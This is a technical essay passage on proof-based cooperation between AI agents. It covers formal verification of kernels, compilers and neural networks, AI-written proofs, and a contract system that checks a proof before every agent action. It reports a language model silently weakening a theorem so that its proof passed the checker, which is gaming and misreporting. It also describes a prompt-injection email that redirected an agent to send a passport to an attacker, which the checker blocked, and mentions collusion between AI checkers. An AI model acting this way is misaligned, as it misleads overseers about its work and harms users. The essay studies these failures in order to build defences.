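The standard would have to fix many details, including the proof system, the method for translating programs into logic, and the maximum length of a proof. Two programs may reject each other if one allows proofs of up to 1 MB and the other allows 2 MB, because those are different checks. Critch and colleagues note more generally that giving implementers more freedom makes verification slower. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid rival versions by having both parties sign a single formal contract. The system that enforces the contract then derives each statement to be proved, so neither party can word it differently.

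If two standards did emerge, an agent could support both. Suppose it cooperates when either ChecksOut or Check₂ accepts. Then it cooperates on every pair that either check accepts, so its owner can truthfully supply a certificate for each. The agent would send both certificates, and each opponent would use the one it can check. The agent is still unexploitable because its own certificates pass whichever check the opponent has passed. Each additional standard requires one more short proof.

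Accepting more than one check works only for "if" promises. An agent that accepts either of two strict checks cooperates on some pairs that the first check rejects, which violates the "only if" part. Owners therefore have to choose between excluding CooperateBot and supporting several standards. If agents from many developers have to deal with each other, I expect supporting several standards to matter more, because certified CooperateBots will probably be rare.

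Another suggestion is to write agents in languages designed for easy analysis. In Coq, Agda or Idris, for example, a programmer can develop a program together with a proof that it does what it should. This makes certificates easier to produce, but two owners can still write incompatible checks in the same language. The language would solve that problem only if the check were built into it, which would amount to adopting a standard check.

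A sufficiently restricted programming language could make certificates unnecessary. Barasz and colleagues studied programs whose moves depend only on what is provable about the opponent. Critch and colleagues say that an algorithm can compute the outcome for any two of these programs without searching through proofs, quickly enough for tournaments with dozens of them. But the algorithm assumes that the programs have unlimited time to search for proofs, and nobody could use such a language to write an agent that negotiates supply contracts.

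For groups, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* proposes that the members agree on one trusted process. The process activates only after verifying that its activation will lead everyone to cooperate, and each member cooperates once it can verify that the process activates. This simplifies the reasoning, and the members no longer need compatible checks of each other. The essay warns that a central process can be manipulated if its verification is unreliable. The construction was meant to avoid Löb's theorem, but the essay acknowledges at the end that the core mechanism resembles it.

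### Who pays for the proofs

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 agents want to deal with each other, that finding a proof takes one hour of computing, and that checking one takes a second. If each agent searches for a proof about each of the other 999, there are 999,000 searches, which take 999,000 hours. If each agent's owner instead finds one proof about that agent, and every agent checks the other 999 proofs, there are 1,000 searches and 999,000 checks, which together take about 1,278 hours.

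| | Every agent searches | Every owner supplies one proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding proofs | 999,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Checking supplied proofs | None | 277.5 hours |
| Total | 999,000 hours (114 years) | 1,277.5 hours (53 days) |
| Share of each agent | 999 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Extra cost when one more agent joins | 2,000 hours | 1 hour 33 minutes |

In this example, searching for proofs takes almost 800 times as much computation as supplying them. A single proof can serve both members of a pair of FairBots, so sharing results could halve the searching, but it would still take almost 400 times as much. The gap grows as agents are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents.

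The comparison assumes that finding a proof takes everyone equally long. In practice the producer has an advantage, because whoever wrote a program usually knows why it works. Necula and Lee, for example, could write the invariants for their checksum routine because they understood the loop.

Having producers supply the proofs also gives owners a reason to write simpler programs, because the owner of a tangled program then has to do the longer proof search instead of leaving it to the recipients. DupocBot already gives owners an incentive to make their programs legible, as Critch and colleagues point out, because it defects against cooperative programs that it cannot analyze. CheckBot makes the incentive more direct, since an agent without a certificate gets no cooperation.

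However, the incentive depends on how many others have certificates. In the game at the start, a certified agent earns 2 points from each certified partner, and an uncertified one earns 0. If a certificate costs the equivalent of 100 points, an owner who plays each partner once needs more than 50 certified partners to make a profit. The first owner to get a certificate has no certified partners. So a market could remain without certificates even if everyone would be better off with them, unless a large customer insists on them or somebody subsidizes the early ones. Critch and colleagues list a related open problem, which is to determine when a population that contains DupocBots will evolve to reward legible cooperation.

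Proofs will also be much harder for some owners to obtain than for others. If an agent's owner cannot afford a good prover, CheckBot treats the agent like DefectBot, even if it is well behaved. But the checker accepts any valid proof, no matter who found it, so the owner can buy one from a specialist. Ciliberto and colleagues likewise let an agent delegate its proofs to a separate prover. The specialist could fail to deliver a proof, but could not get an invalid one past the checker.

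Proving that the rest of the agent cannot interfere with the gate is likely to be the most expensive part. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took more than 13 person-years, according to Jang and colleagues. A small company couldn't afford that, but it wouldn't have to if it could use a gate and sandbox that somebody else had already verified. Ciliberto and colleagues make the same point about their own system, in which one justification of the isolation covers every agent that runs inside it. Large developers would still have an advantage, because they can spread the cost of a proof over many similar agents.

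Making certification easier does not benefit everyone. In the second-price auction described earlier, two bidders could save $70 if one stayed away and the other shared the gain. Normally each would worry that the other might cheat, but certification could remove that worry, at the seller's expense. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned about this kind of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. They suggest that a designer could limit what the systems learn about each other. In their simulations, programs with less information about their opponents generally cooperated less.

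Recipients also have a problem that searching programs don't, because anyone can send them worthless proofs. If a false proof takes a thousandth of a second to send and a full second to check, one machine can keep 1,000 others busy. Stopping at the first invalid line saves little time if the attacker puts the error near the end. Recipients can limit the time they spend on each proof by restricting its length. They could also demand a deposit that they return if the proof is valid, and keep a record of certificates they have already accepted so that regular partners don't have to wait.

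A recipient that runs out of time must not defect. CheckBot has promised to cooperate on every pair that ChecksOut accepts, and its partner may already have relied on that promise. If a flood of bogus proofs makes CheckBot give up on a valid one and defect, the partner gets −1, and an attacker could arrange this. An overloaded agent should refuse to start the game, so that neither side has made a move that the other can exploit.

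## Verifying a whole agent: a kernel, a compiler and a neural network

A short gate lets an owner leave most of the agent out of the proof, but only if the gate alone can enforce the promise. If a company promises that its agent will price every order by an agreed formula, the proof has to cover all the code that affects a price. Until recently, the amount of proof people could write by hand limited how large such a program could be.

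### A kernel and 25 person-years

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers completed their proof in 2009. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof covered 7,500 of those lines of C and took 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 3,500 printed pages. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years in total. About half of that went into verifying the kernel itself, which is close to the figure Jang and colleagues cite, and most of the rest went into tools and proof libraries.

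The specification describes what each kernel operation does, but not how. The main theorem is that the C code never does anything the specification rules out. People can then prove further properties of the specification, which is simpler than the code, and many of these properties carry over to the code. For example, if the specification never lets one program write to another's memory without permission, the C code doesn't either. In principle, a producer could prove that an agent will cooperate in the same way, by showing that a short specification of the agent guarantees cooperation and that the agent's code follows the specification.

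*seL4*, an article on the verification, explains that the original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct, so a compiler error could have broken a property that the developers had proved. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, along with proofs about access control and information flow. The proofs now run to 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, and the developers allow no change to the code until the proofs have passed again. If an owner updated an agent every week, the agent's proofs would likewise have to pass again before each update.

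The original proof had about 27 lines for each verified line of C, and it took 25 person-years to verify 7,500 lines. At that rate, verifying an agent with a million lines would take more than 3,300 person-years, so most owners could not have verified a whole agent.

### A compiler proof that a language model wrote

Compilers are the other classic success. A verified compiler comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. The seL4 project's page on its proofs cites researchers who used about six CPU-years to look for cases in which CompCert, a verified C compiler, produced wrong code. They found none, but they found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

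In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes using a language model to write a proof of this kind. The proof covers one step of CertiCoq, a compiler for the language of the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). This step names every intermediate result, so f(g(x)) becomes "let a = g(x), let b = f(a), return b". The proof shows that if the original program finishes with some result, the translated program finishes with a matching one.

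Human experts had already verified a related step, in a 5,294-line proof that took them several months. The model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, used that proof as a template and produced 7,783 lines in about 96 hours. The new proof is longer partly because context was harder to handle, and probably partly because it is wordier.

Paraskevopoulou divided the work into phases, chose which case to tackle next and explained how the two proofs corresponded. The model's first version of the main theorem was too weak to use inside larger programs, and it fixed this only after Paraskevopoulou pointed it out. Near the end, Paraskevopoulou also repaired two commands by hand. The model still worked unattended for hours at a time. The saving is clearly large but hard to quantify, because Paraskevopoulou kept no log of the human hours and gives no cost in money. The template also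 seems to have mattered a great deal. When Paraskevopoulou first asked the model to finish an abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines, it looped without making progress.

Two of the model's mistakes show what a proof checker can and cannot catch. In one, the model treated two variables as always different. They can be the same, so it could not close the gap in the proof until it added the missing case.

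The other mistake was more dangerous. The theorem was also supposed to cover programs that run forever. The usual technique is to show that the translated program takes at least as many steps as the original, but this stage of the compiler can reduce the number of steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps before translation and two after it. Before the model found this counterexample, it had quietly deleted the requirement about steps from the theorem and filled in a zero where the proof needed a number. Rocq accepted the result because the weakened statement was true. The change was noticed only during work on the top-level theorem, and the finished proof covers only programs that terminate.

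A recipient can avoid this particular trick by setting the specification itself, as the kernel did for packet filters. Otherwise, it has to read the producer's specification closely.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes porting a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks using coding agents working in parallel.

### Fermat in 11 days

The most striking evidence that proofs are getting easier to write comes from mathematics. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but a version that Lean could check was expected to take years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agents took 11 days to do a job for which a mathematician had a five-year grant.

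The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems and has 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people contributed the one-line statement of the goal and some remarks about priorities, but no other Lean code and no mathematics. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded on a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which. Before one agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked that it was true, which caught several false statements early.

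Anthropic says the run produced about six billion output tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word) but gives no price. If I assume, for illustration, a price of $25 per million tokens, the output would cost $150,000, or about $5 per theorem.

In October the company Axiom Math released a proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof covers about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and that the result has about 43.1 million lines of Lean. They found a problem in a published argument and had to use a different one, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

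The Feit–Thompson theorem is one ingredient of the classification. Fifteen people needed six years to write a computer-checked proof of it, according to Han Yangmei (2026) in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a Chinese news report. An AI system other than Axiom's did more than that amount of work in the seven months ending in August 2026. Axiom's agents finished the entire classification less than three months later.

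At seL4's ratio of 27 lines of proof to one of code, 13 million lines would cover a program of about 490,000 lines, and 43.1 million would cover about 1.6 million. These estimates are rough, because machine-written proofs tend to be long-winded and the interactions between parts of a large program may require more proof per line of code. The agents also had detailed human proofs to follow, which the owner of a new program would not have. Still, I think we can no longer safely assume that a million lines of ordinary code are too many to verify.

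A proof of this size would shift some of the work to recipients, because every new partner would have to download and check millions of lines. That is reasonable before a long contract but not before a single purchase. The recipient also has to trust the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let a fake proof of the same theorem pass. Anthropic ran two independent checkers as well as Lean.

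### Somebody still has to say what to prove

Fermat's Last Theorem is an ideal target because its statement takes one line and everyone agrees on what it means. Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, already contained a formal version of the statement, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that the agents had proved that version.

The classification is harder to state. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a formal statement in Lean seven years before Axiom's proof. The theorem is short, but it relies on definitions of every type of group on the list, including 26 exceptional ones. If one of these definitions were wrong, the result could be a valid proof of a different theorem. Writing the statement was substantial work, even though the project deliberately left out the proofs by using an axiom that allows any theorem to be accepted without one.

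People can often write a specification for software, even if it takes effort. For example, a compiler should preserve the meaning of programs, and a pricing agent should follow the price formula. Making proofs easier to produce helps greatly in these cases. It helps much less with an agent that is supposed to "negotiate in good faith", because nobody has written a formal statement of that for the prover to prove. A language model could propose one, but the two parties would still have to decide whether it matches what they mean.

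### Bounding the output of a small network

Many agents make their decisions with a neural network. The code that runs a network is short, but what the network does depends on its *parameters*, often millions or billions of numbers set during training. Usually no one can explain why these numbers work, so a prover has no explanation to translate into logic. A verifier can still calculate limits on the network's output.

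Suppose an agent cooperates whenever the output z of a tiny network is positive. The network receives two numbers about the partner, x and y, and computes:

> h₁ = max(0, x + y)
>
> h₂ = max(0, x − y)
>
> z = h₁ − h₂ − 1

The step max(0, …), called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. Many real networks consist largely of such steps. The specification is that z is positive for every x from 1 to 3 and every y from 1 to 2. Testing individual points cannot establish this, because the region contains infinitely many.

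The quickest method tracks the range of each quantity through the network. Since x + y lies between 2 and 5, so does h₁. Since x − y lies between −1 and 2, h₂ lies between 0 and 2. The lowest output these ranges allow is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the method cannot show that the agent cooperates. But that output cannot occur, because h₁ is 2 only if x is 1 and h₂ is 2 only if x is 3. The method does not record that h₁ and h₂ both depend on x, much as the Linux verifier did not record that the length of a write depended on its starting position.

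A case split gives the exact answer:

- If x is at least y, then h₂ = x − y. So z = (x + y) − (x − y) − 1 = 2y − 1, which is at least 1.
- If x is less than y, then h₂ = 0. So z = x + y − 1, which is also at least 1.

The number of cases can double with every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative. With 300 such ReLUs, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A compromise is to replace the awkward step with a straight line. Between −1 and 2, max(0, t) never rises above the line ⅔(t + 1). So h₂ is at most ⅔(x − y + 1), and therefore:

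> z ≥ (x + y) − ⅔(x − y + 1) − 1 = ⅓x + 5⁄3 y − 5⁄3

The right side is smallest when x and y are both 1, where it equals ⅓. This is less than the true minimum of 1, but the specification only requires a positive value.

| Method | Guaranteed minimum of z | Does it prove cooperation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate ranges | −1 | No |
| Straight-line bound | ⅓ | Yes |
| Case split | 1 | Yes |

The best verifiers combine the last two methods. They calculate straight-line bounds for the whole region and split it into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

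### What network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their tools every year in a competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. These are some of the networks:

| Task | Parameters | Property to prove |
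| --- | --- | --- |
| Control a simulated quadrotor drone | 275 | The controller is stable within a region |
| Classify sentences sent to a chatbot | About 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's numerical code gets the right class |
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions over ranges of aircraft states |
| Classify images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each color value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
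| Classify photographs with VGGNet16 | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, so AI is also reducing the effort this kind of work takes.

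These results are impressive, but the verified properties are narrow. The 138-million-parameter network is about as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, yet the competition included only 18 questions about it, each about slight changes to one image. The transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of images correctly. Even networks that researchers train to be easy to verify can be hard to verify. One of these classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% that small changes would not affect the answer. For almost 7% of the images, it reached no verdict within 1,000 seconds.

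The competition also doesn't produce the kind of certificate a recipient needs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool reports that a property holds, others have to trust the tool or repeat the calculation. The organizers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. A certificate for the tiny network above would only have to list the two cases and the inequality for each, but one for a large network might have to list every case the tool considered.

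Many verifiers model a neural network using exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. Ladner and colleagues point out that a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid or invalid depending on the software that runs the network.

### Why "this language model will cooperate" is different

The chatbot problem in the table is the closest to a promise about language. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks, so a developer might want to prove that its system recognizes the question. The researchers took sentences that ask it, generated rewordings, and used an existing language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around the versions of each sentence. The verifier has to show that a small classifier recognizes every point in each box as the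 question.

The proof covers the classifier but not the language model that produces the numbers. A rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover how the chatbot will answer once it has recognized the question.

Ladner and colleagues cite early work aimed at large GPT models, but larger verifiers would remove only part of the difficulty. Image verification works because the right answer is the same throughout the region. A photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat after every pixel changes slightly. But suppose a language model plays the one-shot game from the start of this report, reading the opponent's code and replying with a single word. Changing one word in that code can turn a cooperator into a defector, so the right reply may differ for two almost identical inputs.

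It is easy to write an exact specification that ignores the opponent, such as "The model replies 'cooperate' to every input." But this describes CooperateBot, which anyone can exploit. "The model cooperates with every opponent that cooperates with it" is closer to what its owner wants. To prove that, a verifier would need to know how each possible opponent behaves, and no range of input numbers contains this information. The gate avoids the problem by requiring a proof from the opponent, which is one reason to let a few lines of ordinary code decide whether to cooperate.

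Outside such games, there isn't even an exact statement to prove. A supplier's agent may exchange hundreds of messages over a year, and whether a message is cooperative depends on its meaning, on what came before and on what the other side does next. Engineers face a simpler version of this problem when a neural network controls a machine. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) reports on a competition in verifying such networks together with a mathematical model of the system they control. Verifying a negotiating agent this way would require a model of the other negotiator.

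A proof about a network applies to only one set of parameters. If the developer trains the model further, the old proof no longer applies, even if the change seems harmless.

### Letting the model write a short program

If nobody can verify the model, it could write a short program to act in its place. Others could then read the program and perhaps prove something about it.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried the first half of this idea. They point out that giving one neural network the parameters of another is impractical, partly because two networks can behave alike but have completely different parameters. They therefore represent each agent's strategy as source code. A language model, o4-mini, reads the other agent's code and writes a program that should do well against it. The researchers run the program, and the model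 uses any error messages and a record of the moves and payoffs to revise it. They then repeat the process for the other agent. At the end, the procedure keeps the pair of programs that earned the most in total.

The tests of this method used three games in which two players each choose one of three moves. In the "climbing game", both players get 11 if they choose the best pair of moves, but both can lose 30 if one of them chooses wrong. The programs reached the best possible total, 22, immediately. They also found the best outcome in the other two games, after a single update in one of them.

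In the fourth task, which was harder, two agents move around a grid and must stand next to a piece of food and load it at the same time. Some runs came close to the best known score of 0.554, but the average fluctuated and fell in the later stages. At some steps the model wrote code that didn't run. Lin and colleagues kept the programs from step 16, which had the highest score, and acknowledge that the method isn't stable yet.

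These experiments provide little evidence about commitment because neither player can gain by betraying the other. In the three small games both players always receive the same payoff, and in the foraging task they share the rewards. The method also wouldn't protect a player who had something to lose. The model reads the opponent's code while writing its own, but the finished program doesn't read it again, so an opponent could show a cooperative program and then run a different one.

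Nothing in the system is proved, either. Lin and colleagues describe their approach as a relaxation of formal proof and call the language model an "approximate interpreter" of the other program. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, whose prediction tests included the same model, with having the idea first. Those tests showed that a model's reading of code is often right but isn't guaranteed to be.

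The missing half looks feasible, though. Suppose a model writes this program for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma:

1. In the first round, cooperate.
2. In every later round, defect if the partner defected in the round before, and otherwise cooperate.

The specification could be "this program never defects unless its partner defected in the previous round". The proof has one case for each line of the program, and a model that can help prove Fermat's Last Theorem could easily write it. The recipient could check the certificate without knowing anything about the model, but it would still need assurance that this program, rather than the model, makes the moves.

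The owner gives up the model's judgment. If a flood delays a delivery, the program may count the delay as a defection and retaliate, although the model would have recognized it as an accident. The program could use the model to classify the partner's actions, but then its owner could prove only that it never defects unless the model classifies an action as a defection. A dishonest or confused model could do so wrongly at any time.

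A short program is therefore a good substitute when the parties can settle the rules in advance, as with prices, quantities and deadlines. For work that needs the model's judgment at every step, it makes more sense to leave the model in charge and check each action it requests.

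## Contracts that require a proof before every action

Ciliberto and colleagues let the model choose its actions and don't try to verify the model itself. Like a typical AI agent, theirs reasons, calls a tool that books a room or sends an email, reads the result and continues. But each tool call must come with a proof that the call respects a contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before carrying out the call. If the proof fails, the Airlock only returns an error message, and the agent can repair the proof or try something else.

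The certificate therefore covers a single action instead of a whole program. The author of a packet filter had to prove in advance that the filter would be safe on every packet. An agent working for a month only has to justify each action before taking it, and it can use everything it has learned by then.

The Airlock also runs the agent in a sandbox that can connect only to the contract's tools and, if the contract allows it, the company that runs the agent's language model. The Airlock holds the money, documents and passwords that the contract protects. Anyone can host an Airlock, because both parties can verify its software through remote attestation, in which the computer's hardware certifies which program is running.

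### A contract for a family trip

The main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange three hotel nights and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, and the agency has interests of its own, since one hotel pays it a commission. Both sides sign these terms:

| Subject | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Budget | The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees |
| Hotels | Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
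| Passport | Only the consulate receives it |
| Goal | Confirmed bookings for nights 1, 2 and 3, and a granted visa |
| Payment | The Airlock holds €300 in escrow, separate from the budget, and pays it to the agency once the agent proves the goal |
| Refund | The Airlock returns the €300 if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

The limits on the budget, hotels and passport are *clauses*, which must hold at every moment while the contract is running. The goal only has to hold when the agent claims the payment.

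The Airlock holds the €300 in escrow because otherwise either side could cheat. If the family paid afterwards, it could refuse to pay once the work was done, and if it paid in advance, the agency could keep the money and do nothing.

To make these terms provable, Ciliberto and colleagues need a few definitions:

- The *state* is what the tools would report, at a given moment, about everything the contract concerns. Here it includes the money committed, the bookings, the recorded ratings, the recipients of the passport, the visa's status and the time. C(s) means that state s satisfies all the clauses.
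- A *tool* is an operation that the agent can request, together with a model of its possible effects. D(i, s, s′) means that if the tool runs with input i from state s, the system may be in state s′ at some moment during the run.
- The *view* is the part of the state that the agent can see. The travel agent sees all the records and the messages it retrieves, but not the contents of the passport.

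### The statement the agent has to prove

The Airlock writes the statement itself, as the kernel did for packet filters. If the agent could see the whole state s, the central condition would be:

> for every state s′, if D(i, s, s′), then C(s′)

The model lists possibilities and doesn't predict which will occur. A hotel may confirm a booking, refuse it or never answer, and the clauses must hold in each case. They must also hold partway through, for instance while a payment is in transit.

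This condition has a loophole. A statement about every outcome is automatically true if there are no outcomes. The tool that pays out the escrow has a model that admits outcomes only when the goal is true, since that is how the contract restricts payment. On the day of signing, the goal is false and the model admits nothing, so the condition would hold trivially and the agency could collect €300 without doing any work. The agent must therefore also prove:

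> there is at least one state s′ with D(i, s, s′)

The agent usually cannot see the whole state, and several states may fit its view. Suppose the family could also make bookings from the same budget, and the agent could see only that the total so far was between €1,000 and €1,200. A booking for €900 would be fine if the total were €1,000, but would bring it to €2,100 if it were €1,200. The agent can't rule that out, so it could spend at most €800. The complete statement, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the *obligation*, covers every state that fits the view v:

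> for every state s in which the contract is running, if View(s) = v and C(s), then at least one state s′ has D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C(s′)

The agent may assume C(s), because the checks on earlier calls have kept the clauses true.

This is also the minimum a safe system must require. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any rule that decides from the same view and admits only calls that are safe according to the models rejects every call whose obligation is false.

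### Proofs about a world that keeps changing

The state may change while the agent writes a proof and the checker verifies it. The Airlock can't hold prices or time fixed, so it requires proofs that allow for the delay.

While the agent works, the Airlock repeatedly runs a *control step*, which waits, corrects a developing problem or ends the contract. After each step, the Airlock publishes a numbered view. When the agent requests a call, it specifies the view it used and a number n, and it must prove that the call would still be safe after up to n control steps. If more than n steps pass before the Airlock can run the call, the request expires.

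Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate control with an agent that runs cloud computing jobs on a budget. Suppose the budget is €100, the running jobs cost at most €2 per minute, and stopping them takes up to 3 minutes. The clause has to keep €6 in reserve, so the bill may not exceed €94 while the jobs are running normally. A control step can safely wait one minute if the bill is at most €92, and it stops the jobs if the bill is higher.

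Now suppose the agent wants to launch another job, which raises the maximum cost to €4 per minute, and launching takes up to a minute. The launch can add €4 to the bill, and the reserve for stopping everything rises to €12. With a bill of €50 and an allowance of five control steps, the bill could reach €60 before the launch. The total is 60 + 4 + 12 = 76, so the agent can prove that it stays within the limit of 100. With a bill of €80, the same allowance gives 90 + 4 + 12 = 106, and the proof fails. The agent could still launch the job with an allowance of two steps, since 84 + 4 + 12 = 100, but only if it finished the proof in time. A slow prover therefore limits what the agent can do, even if it eventually finds every proof.

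The Airlock also rejects any request based on a view taken before the agent's latest call. Without this rule, the travel agent could look at an empty ledger, prove that a €1,100 hotel booking fits the budget, use the same view to prove that a second €1,100 booking fits, and spend €2,200.

### A rejected booking, an accepted one and the payment

In the session that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the commission, for €260. Nobody has rated the hotel, so booking it would make the clause on ratings false. The obligation is therefore false, and since a sound proof system contains no proof of a false statement, the Airlock rejects the call.

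The agent then asks the expert, the AI model that the parties appointed to judge hotels, to rate the Belvedere. The expert gives it a 5. The agent asks again and gets the same 5, because the tool stores the first verdict. Storing it matters because a language model's answers can vary. If the expert had a 10% chance each time of giving a poor hotel at least a 7, an agent that could ask 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting such a rating.

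The Hotel Aurora gets an 8, and the agent requests a room there for night 1 at up to €900. In words, the proof is:

1. The view shows that the agent has committed nothing so far.
2. Whatever the booking service answers, the call commits at most €900, and 0 + 900 is at most 2,000.
3. The only booking the call can add is at the Aurora, which has a recorded rating of 8.
4. The call doesn't send the passport to anyone.
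5. The model admits at least one outcome, such as a confirmed booking.

In Lean, this takes one line, which splits the proof into a case for each possible tool response and checks each case by calculation. The Airlock accepts the proof, books the room and records €900 as committed.

A fixed limit of €600 per night would also protect the budget, but it would block this booking, even though the agent could spend €500 on each of the other nights and finish at €1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues use this comparison to argue that proofs leave an agent more freedom than fixed rules do. The comparison somewhat overstates their system's advantage. A rule that adds each new amount to the running total would also allow the booking, without needing a proof. A short ordinary program could check every condition in the travel contract.

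Proofs are more useful where no program can decide in every case whether an action complies with the contract. For example, a contract might let an agent run its own code on a client's data, as long as the code never changes the data. By Rice's theorem, any fixed rule that blocks all harmful programs would also block some harmless ones. The agent could instead supply a proof that the program it wants to run never changes the data.

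Later in the session, the agent downloads its email and finds a message, supposedly from the visa office, asking for the passport to be sent to a different address. This is a prompt injection, a text written to make an AI agent follow an attacker's instructions. It works, and the agent tries to send the passport, but the Airlock rejects the call because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock can't recognize an attack, or the agency's self-interest in the Belvedere, but it doesn't need to. The agent also can't copy the passport into another message, because it never receives the contents.

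The agent requests its payment while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock rejects the request. The agent repeats the request once it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. The goal is now true, Lean confirms this by calculation, and the Airlock pays the agency €300 without giving the family an opportunity to object.

### What the contract guarantees

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The argument goes from one operation to the next:

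1. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses.
2. Suppose the clauses hold when the agent's call begins. The checker has accepted a proof that every effect in the tool's model satisfies them. The tool's real effects are all in the model, so the clauses hold throughout the call.
3. A control step preserves the clauses for the same reason. The proof for control steps is one that the Airlock checks before the contract starts.
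4. Each operation begins in the state where the previous one ended, so the clauses continue to hold until the contract closes.

A second theorem concerns payment. If the Airlock pays the agency, the goal was true when the payment procedure began. If the contract has a deadline, either the payment procedure or the refund begins by the deadline.

Neither theorem guarantees that the family will get its trip. An agent that does nothing for 30 days doesn't violate any clause, and the family only gets its €300 back. The theorems also don't guarantee that a bank will complete a transfer that the Airlock has ordered.

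The guarantees depend on seven assumptions. The examples of failure here apply them to the travel contract.

| Assumption | Meaning | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements | A bug lets a false proof pass |
| Coverage | The models include everything the tools can do to the state | The booking tool can commit €950 when the agent asked for €900 |
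| Start and control | The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and control steps preserve them | A control step waits past the deadline |
| Execution | The Airlock works as specified and runs exactly the call that the proof describes | The amount changes after the check |
| Fidelity | The records stay true of the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records list as held |
| Adequacy | The clauses are enough to give the protection that the parties specified | The recorded total leaves out a tax due at the hotel |
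| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own copy of the payment password |

None of these assumptions is about the agent's motives or abilities, so the parties can examine the system once and then use it with any agent, including a hostile one. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails.

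If an outside company runs the agent's language model, that company receives everything the agent sends to the model, even though the agent is isolated and the Airlock checks every tool call. The family must either allow the company to read its messages or require the agency to run the model on a protected machine.

### True proofs about the wrong thing

A valid proof may still fail to protect the parties if the tool's model is inaccurate or the contract doesn't express what they meant.

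Payments show how much depends on the model. In the system that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the payment tool records an amount in a ledger before requesting, for example, a single-use card with that limit from the payment provider. The order matters because a merchant may charge the card before the tool receives the provider's response. If the tool recorded only completed charges, the ledger would leave out money that merchants could still collect.

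The total charged then stays within the budget as long as two inequalities hold for every payment:

> amount charged ≤ limit on the card ≤ amount in the ledger

The Airlock can guarantee the second by recording each card's limit before it issues the card, but the first depends on the provider. Suppose the provider lets merchants exceed a card's limit by 10%. The agent books rooms for €900, €500 and €500, so the ledger shows €1,900, but the hotels can charge up to €2,090. Every proof the agent supplied is still valid. The tool could avoid the problem by recording each limit plus the tolerance, but only if its developer knew about the tolerance.

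A booking confirmation raises a similar difficulty. The Airlock can verify that a message came from the booking service, but this doesn't show that the hotel will keep the room. If "confirmed" means only that the service sent a confirmation, the record remains true after the hotel cancels, and the agency can collect its €300 for a trip that is missing a night. If it means that the hotel is holding the room, the contract depends on the hotel honoring its confirmations until a stated time, and the agent must claim payment before then. A Lean proof can't establish that the hotel is reliable, so the evidence has to come from testing, the service's rules or an ordinary legal agreement with the hotel.

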